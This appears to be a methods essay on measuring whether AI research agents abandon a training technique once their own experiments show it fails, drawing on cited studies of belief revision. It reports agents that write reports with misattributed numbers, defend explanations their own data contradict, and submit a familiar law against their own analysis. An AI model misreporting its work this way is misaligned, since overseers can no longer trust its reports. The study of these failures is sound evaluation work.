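In open discovery, an agent that rejects the familiar law still has to invent another one. It may submit the old law even though it knows the law is wrong, because it has nothing better. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that *NewtonBench* makes the search easier by telling the agent which variables matter, but the agent must still find the formula. On the hand-sign task, the agent already has an alternative to flips, which is the starting code. The other main variants also have an ordinary alternative, such as group normalization.

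A machine learning variant is therefore closer to *SciGame*'s candidate-guided setting than to open discovery. GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.7% on altered historical laws probably better predicts how a strong agent would handle a failed technique than the 0% without candidates does. It may be too optimistic, because Sol was given both formulas and noise-free data, and was told the law might be unfamiliar. An agent using flips has to choose to test them and then judge whether a lower score is more than noise.

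Showing an agent the candidate formulas can also change what it expects. With no observations, GPT-5.5 made accurate predictions for 36.1% of the altered recent laws but only 9.7% of the originals. Perhaps it saw two formulas and guessed that the stranger one was the point of the test. Asking an agent too early whether flips help or harm could prompt the same guess.

Agents also have better reasons to trust a law of physics than a training technique. Coulomb's law has held up in more than two centuries of experiments, so an agent that measures a different force might reasonably suspect the instrument. Batch normalization is a technique that usually helps, but engineers often find that such techniques fail on a particular dataset, so an agent should need less evidence to give it up than to doubt Coulomb's law.

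## Interpreting an agent that keeps using the failed technique

An agent that adds a famous technique at the start of a reversed task has made no mistake, because it has no results yet and the technique helps on most tasks. The designer has to decide how many bad results from the agent's own runs should be enough for it to drop the technique. If the agent is still using the technique well past that point, the designer needs to find out why.

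### How many bad results are enough

Bayes' rule gives a rough answer to when an agent should change its mind. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) applies it to an agent choosing between a familiar physical law and an altered one. The agent starts with some odds in favor of the familiar law. Each observation multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation is under each law. The agent should switch once the evidence for the altered law outweighs its starting odds.

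The same calculation works for a training technique. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent is 95% sure that batch normalization adds 1 point of accuracy on this task, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it costs 1 point. The standard deviation between seeds is 0.8 points. The agent makes paired comparisons, each with one run that uses the technique and one that doesn't. The difference between the two runs has a variance of 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. An observed difference of d points multiplies the odds of harm by

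exp(−2d / 1.28).

The odds of harm start at 5 to 95, or about 0.05. Each loss of 1 point multiplies them by about 4.8, and each gain of 1 point divides them by the same number. After one, two and three such losses, the odds rise to 0.25, 1.2 and 5.7.

| Paired comparisons | Belief that the technique helps, if each comparison shows a 1-point loss | Chance that an ideal agent still keeps a technique that really costs 1 point |
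|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 78% |
| 2 | 45% | 47% |
| 3 | 15% | 28% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 3% |

The last column accounts for luck, because real results vary around the true loss. The ideal agent follows Bayes' rule exactly and keeps the technique as long as it is more likely to help than to harm. Even this agent would keep a harmful technique more than a quarter of the time after three comparisons, so keeping it at that point can be sound statistical reasoning rather than persistence. But to still believe in the technique after eight losses of 1 point, an agent would have to start with odds of more than 268,000 to 1 in the technique's favor.

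In this model, the ideal agent changes its mind when total losses exceed total gains by about 1.9 points, whether that takes one comparison or six. It needs less evidence when the effects are larger. If flips either add or subtract 3 points on the hand-sign task, a single observed loss of 3 points multiplies the odds that flips are harmful by more than a million.

The 50% threshold assumes that the possible gain and loss are equal. A technique that might add 5 points or subtract 1 is worth keeping until the chance that it helps falls below one in six. The calculation also leaves out the possibility of a bug, which matters a good deal in practice.

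### Measuring persistence

The designer should define the turning point before running any agent. For example, it could be the first moment when the agent's paired comparisons add up to a loss of 1.9 points. Anything the agent does with the technique after that point counts as persistence.

Suppose an agent has 30 runs. The first six form three paired comparisons of results with and without the technique, with differences of +0.4, −1.5 and −1.2 points, so the evidence turns against the technique at run 6. The agent still uses it in runs 7 to 14, drops it for six runs, and uses it again in runs 21 to 30. Of these 18 later runs with the technique, four belong to new paired comparisons, none of which favors it.

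| Measure | How to count it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Share of runs after the turn that use the technique, not counting new paired comparisons | 14 of 24 |
| Returns | Times the agent drops the technique and restores it without new evidence in its favor | 1 |
| Final submission | Whether the submitted network uses the technique | Yes |
| Report | Whether the agent writes that the technique helps, harms, makes no difference or went untested | "Helps" |

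These measures can conflict. An agent might spend half of its remaining runs trying to make the technique work and then leave it out of the final network. That may waste computing time, but the agent has followed its results. Another agent might never revisit the technique but still submit it because it happened to be in the best script.

Spending a large share of the budget on the failed technique is weak evidence of persistence on its own, because agents can also concentrate too much on a technique that works. *Automating ML for Science* describes agents that found a helpful activation function in the first hour and often spent the rest of the run tuning seeds and learning rates around it. Comparing the technique's share of the budget on the reversed and original versions of the task helps to separate this habit from persistence.

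Tuning a failed technique can also look like progress. If an agent lowers the flip probability from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.05, accuracy on the reversed hand signs rises each time, because fewer pictures get the wrong label. The agent may conclude that it is finding the right flip probability when the best value is zero. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) recommends responding to a pattern of null results with a new hypothesis instead of further parameter changes. For scoring, the designer can record the flip probability and count any value above zero as use of the technique.

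### Checking the report against the log

A report may contain real numbers and still misstate what the agent found. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers that agents had written for *Into the Unknown*. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed values. So if an agent reports 83.0% accuracy "with flips", the designer has to find the run that produced 83.0% and check whether it used flips.

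Research agents may also defend mechanisms that their own data contradict, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who cite Eulig. The evidence is a small and rather specific experiment. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) asked coding agents to find a way to distinguish two particles, muons and electrons, by when their light reaches a detector. The agents ran a physics simulation at several distances. In 4 of 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 by two Gemini models, the agent got a result that held up on the data it presented, but defended it with an explanation that its own simulations contradicted or that it had extended beyond the distances it had tested.

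The instructions for five of the Claude attempts contained a false claim that electrons should produce a larger share of early light. All five agents measured the opposite and rejected the claim. One of them then chose a different signal, the spread of the arrival times, and justified it by saying that muon tracks spread the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It failed to check this explanation against its own table, which gave 6.7 nanoseconds at the shortest distance.

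Eulig presents these cases as proof that the failure exists, without estimating how common it is. One person coded all the attempts, and each set of instructions had only five. The false claim also came from the prompt, so the agents' readiness to reject it is poor evidence that they would reject a belief learned in training.

The designer can borrow Eulig's proposed check by turning the agent's explanation into a prediction about a setting that the agent did not use to support it, then looking up or running that setting. Suppose an agent sees flips lower accuracy from 80.1% to 74.2% and writes that the network is too small to benefit from the extra variety. If so, flips should reduce a wider network's accuracy by less. In the history used earlier for the replays, flips lowered the wider network's accuracy from 83.0% to 77.3%, almost the same loss, so the explanation fails. An explanation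 that passes the check could still be wrong.

### Agents that never produce the evidence

An agent can avoid the turning point by never training without the technique, as happened in 14 of the 100 matched sets in the earlier illustration. This is a failure of experimental design, and psychologists have studied a very similar failure since 1960.

In Peter Wason's experiment, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guessed "even numbers in increasing order" and tried 8, 10, 12 would hear "yes" but learn little, because that triple fits both the guess and the real rule. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was wrong.

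Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave this game to language models in 11 set-ups, some with reasoning turned on and some without. They divided the number of triples each model predicted would break its current rule by the number it predicted would fit. People had averaged 1.79 if their first guess at the rule was correct and 0.24 if it was wrong. The models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 across the 11 set-ups.

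Jhaveri and colleagues then told the models to pick a property of their last triple and try its opposite, or to track two complementary rules at once. They report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, which matches the averages for the six set-ups with reasoning. Without reasoning, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt but fell to 13% with the second.

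The ratio explains only part of a model's success. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Jhaveri and colleagues also acknowledge the long-standing objection that a test a person expects to succeed can still refute the guess if the true rule is narrower than the guess. Still, *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) also reports a link between one-sided testing and failure. In 1,200 similar games, the share of tests a model expected to succeed was a strong predictor of failure.

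The designer can measure one-sided testing by counting the runs that could have produced evidence against flips. If there are none, the agent has no such evidence to ignore, and the remedy is a prompt or training method that makes it test the ideas it favors.

### How often agents revise their beliefs

Ríos-García and colleagues provide the most evidence on belief revision, and two of the patterns they define are good measures of persistence. In a "contradiction without repair", evidence contradicts a hypothesis and the agent neither revises it nor proposes an alternative. In a "fixed belief trace", the agent never revises a hypothesis. The researchers drew 626 logs from more than 25,000 runs and had a language model label every hypothesis, test and piece of evidence, and the links between them. Three experts checked 25 of the logs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels. The table gives the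 share of logs that contain each pattern.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence collected but not used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No hypothesis revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Contradiction left without repair | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |

The figures given earlier, 68% for ignored evidence and 26% for revision after contrary evidence, don't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence. A log counts towards the 68% if it contains any unused result, so an agent that collects more results has more chances to be counted. Sonnet made the most tool calls of the three models and had the highest rates of both unused evidence and revision. The 26% is a share of all logs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent.

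The last two rows are more relevant. Sonnet's logs contained a revision nearly twice as often as an unrepaired contradiction, while the two were about equally common in GPT-4o's logs. Some logs may contain both, but the rows suggest that these older models sometimes revised and sometimes persisted, which is less discouraging than the headline figures.

A more direct method is to make the agent write down its beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol to do this. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability, and can change it only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can mark a hypothesis as supported if the probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted if it is 0.2 or below. In the tasks, the agent had to work out which crystal structure a simulation would favor for each material in a family, and why.

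An agent that planned in the ordinary way, using the same model and tools, spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on explicit changes of belief. The comparison uses only three runs per agent, and the planning agent had no register for its beliefs, so it may have changed them without recording it. Agents using the protocol did overturn hypotheses. One gave a plausible textbook mechanism a probability of 0.50, tested it and lowered the probability to 0.14.

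However, no agent ever overturned a hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agents may have given high probabilities only to ideas that deserved them, or may not have tested those ideas severely enough. The first explanation has some support, because the average starting probability was 0.35 for new hypotheses and 0.81 for those that merged earlier ones, which the agent had often already tested. A counterfactual variant could help decide between the two explanations, because the agent would strongly believe a hypothesis that the designer knows is false.

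A designer could use the same idea to compare an agent with the yardstick. After each paired comparison, the designer asks a copy of the agent how likely the technique is to help, and checks whether the probability falls roughly from 95% to 80%, then 45%, then 15%. Only the copy should see the question, because it could give the agent itself a hint.

### Six explanations and how to test them

An agent may still submit flips after the evidence has clearly turned against them. There are at least six possible reasons, and the log alone is often not enough to tell them apart. To investigate, the designer can return to the point where the agent made its final choice, change one thing and ask it to choose again. Like a replay with permuted feedback, this takes a few calls to the model and usually little or no training.

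| Explanation | Change in the follow-up run | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent thinks the losses are noise | Add 20 finished runs with the technique and 20 without | The agent drops the technique |
| It suspects a bug | Add evidence that the code works correctly | It stops debugging and drops the technique |
| It knows no alternative | Supply a working substitute, or state that the starting script is an acceptable submission | It switches |
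| It has lost the results from its context | Put a short table of its own results beside the final question | It drops the technique |
| The instructions favor the technique | Delete the sentence that does so | It drops the technique |
| Its prior overrides the evidence | Replace the technique with an unfamiliar one that has the same results | It drops the unfamiliar technique but keeps the famous one |

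The designer should also repeat the unchanged decision several times for comparison. If the agent keeps flips in nine of ten unchanged repeats but in only two of ten with the results table, the table changed the decision. More than one change may have this effect, since an agent can be unsure about noise and also have forgotten half of its results.

More runs can settle whether a loss is noise, but they can't rule out a bug in the agent's code, which would lower accuracy in every run. An agent that has seen eight losses from the same script has good evidence that the script is worse, but it may still reasonably wonder whether it implemented flips correctly. The designer can check by running the agent's flip code on both matched versions. If the code raises accuracy on the original data and lowers it on the reversed data, the code works and the data explain the loss. The agent doesn't have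 the original data, but it can look at a few flipped pictures and their labels, and it has a weaker excuse if it keeps blaming a bug without looking.

An agent may keep a bad method because it knows no alternative and believes it has to submit something. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report a case in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

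One agent had to design a detector for changes in the kind of data a model receives. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With about 110 hours left before the original deadline, it began to argue that no such detector could exist, and never went back to look for another approach. Neither agent restarted its project, although their own automated reviews repeatedly recommended rejection.

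Kirgis and colleagues note that the agents had to produce a paper and could not decline, which may have pushed this agent towards a negative result. The co-authors disagree about the cause, and their suggestions include a lack of creativity and a fixation on early conclusions. A second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, made many of the same mistakes on that question. The evidence comes from only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

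The detector agent abandoned promising ideas too early, on weak evidence, and then held on too long to the conclusion it had drawn from those tests. A designer who measured only how quickly an agent drops a technique would have scored it well.

An agent may keep using a failed technique because its earlier results are no longer in its context. When a long run exceeds the model's context limit, the software shortens or restarts the conversation. In the detector experiment, a software fault forced 14 restarts, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. The other agent had five restarts and made similar mistakes, so lost context was probably not the main cause. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a common remedy, in which the agent rereads a compact summary of the project at each turn.

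But a long history can affect an agent even when nothing is missing from it. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave models a search task in an invented world, with a history of ten steps that had led to a dead end. They compared this with a neutral history of the same shape and length, made of irrelevant searches. Eight of nine models switched to a productive line of search less often after the dead end than after the neutral history. For seven of the eight, the difference was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in every case with no history, in 87% with the neutral history and in 23.5% after the dead end, so the length of the history explains only 13 of the 76.5 points it lost.

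Describing the failed work as the model's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. This is evidence against the idea that the models were defending their earlier choices. They may have just continued the pattern in the prompt. For the hand-sign task, the designer should therefore test the agent with a short results table added to the full log, and again with the table replacing the log. If the agent drops flips only when the table replaces the log, the long record of scripts with flips probably kept it using them, since it had the results in both tests.

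An agent may keep using the failed technique because of what it was told. For example, the task description might tell it to "use standard augmentation", or a supervisor might say they expect flips to help. Xiao and Yu tested a mild version of this by adding a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

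The models also failed at different stages. The two GPT models found less of the evidence against the suggestion, and Qwen3-Next often found it but didn't open it. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it but still answered wrongly more often than they did without the suggestion. Telling the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points, although it opened hardly any more of that evidence. MiniMax opened more of it, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. So an agent told to look for contrary results may run the right experiments and still make the wrong choice.

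Some instructions favor famous techniques in less obvious ways. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes a rule requiring the agent to cite a paper for each hypothesis or label it as its own extrapolation. The rule was meant to steer the agent away from trivial configuration changes, and it did. But it would also make batch normalization easy to justify, because few techniques have more papers to cite.

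**The agent's prior belief in the technique may be overriding the evidence.** Counterfactual variants are built to test this explanation, but the designer should consider it last. The best support for it is still Zhang and Li's name-hiding test, in which agents followed reversed data far more often when the names were hidden.

In one clear case from Chauhan's study, an agent had to find the law of a drag force from measurements. Its analysis favored a force that grew with speed to the power of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but it reported the familiar law, in which force is proportional to speed, saying it was simpler. The simpler law even passed the test of its predictions. On altered gravity, however, agents found the unfamiliar exponent in four of five attempts, so agents do not always choose the familiar law. Chauhan had graded only 22 of the 60 planned trials, and just two of those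 used unaltered laws, too few to measure how a law's familiarity affected the results.

Some evidence points the other way. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested five models on seven datasets in which the task was to find the best protein, reaction or material in a few rounds of experiments. They estimated each model's beliefs from its written reasoning and, separately, from its choices. A rational agent can't predict which way the next result will move its beliefs, because if it could, it would already have moved them. Beliefs that drift back towards the starting point indicate an overly strong prior, and beliefs that swing too far and then reverse indicate overreaction. All five models overreacted, including when the prompt gave full chemical names.

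The models nevertheless kept choosing candidates close to those they had already tried. Akke and colleagues call this context-stickiness. Removing the history from the prompt restored exploration. An agent that behaved this way on the hand-sign task would keep flips because most of its earlier scripts had them, and a grader could easily mistake that for a preference for a famous technique. The follow-up run with an unfamiliar technique distinguishes the two explanations, because an agent that copies its history should keep that technique too.

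These results don't rule out an overriding prior for batch normalization. A model choosing among many reagents is probably seldom 95% sure of the answer, so its beliefs can change a lot. But the results do make it unsafe to assume that a prior is the cause whenever an agent keeps using a failed technique.

### The value of strong priors in research

One objection to the test is that good researchers are stubborn. Promising methods often fail at first because of a bad learning rate or a small mistake, and a scientist who gave up at the first bad result would discover very little. Agents also give up too early. *Agon* (2026) describes language models that abandon a direction after a single negative experiment. In the long-horizon project on network architectures, the agent became cautious after one bold attempt failed, and stayed that way until someone prompted it to take risks again.

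The objection is right about early failures, and the yardstick already allows for them. An agent can keep a technique through one loss of 1 point if its prior is 95%, through two if it is 99%, and through four if it is 99.9%. An agent that starts with a well-founded belief therefore isn't penalized for ignoring some bad luck, but it can't justify giving the same answer after eight losses as after one.

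The prior also has to be about the task at hand. It is reasonable to be 99.9% sure that batch normalization is a good technique, but much harder to defend being that sure it will help this particular network on this particular dataset.

Stubbornness is more useful when an agent is choosing what to investigate than when it is choosing what to submit. A technique with a 15% chance of helping may deserve several more runs, especially if a fix would be useful elsewhere, and some of the best research starts with a refusal to accept a failure. An agent can do those runs and still leave the technique out of the network it submits, and describe the technique's failures in its report. The budget measure should therefore carry less weight than the final submission and the report.

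### What persistence implies about the original score

Suppose batch normalization really adds 1 point on the original task, with the same noise as before. An agent that has no prior and trusts a single paired comparison will wrongly drop the technique 19% of the time. The ideal agent with a 95% prior will drop it about 0.5% of the time, and an agent that never looks at its results will never drop it. If this is the only task in the test, the agent that ignores its results therefore gets the best average score.

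A high score on the original task still accurately measures the network the agent built. It also suggests that the agent will do well on other tasks where the usual techniques work. But if the agent keeps using the technique on the reversed version, where it fails, the designer can't conclude that the agent used it on the original in response to the results there.

The matched sets show how much of the original score this affects. In the earlier illustration, the agent kept flips on the reversed version in 22 of the 92 sets where it had correctly used them on the original. If the two versions are equally hard, it would probably have used flips in about 24% of its successful original runs regardless of the data. The agent persisted against clear evidence in only eight of the 22 sets, or about 9% of the successes. Better experimental habits might fix the other 14 even if the agent still believed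 in flips just as strongly.
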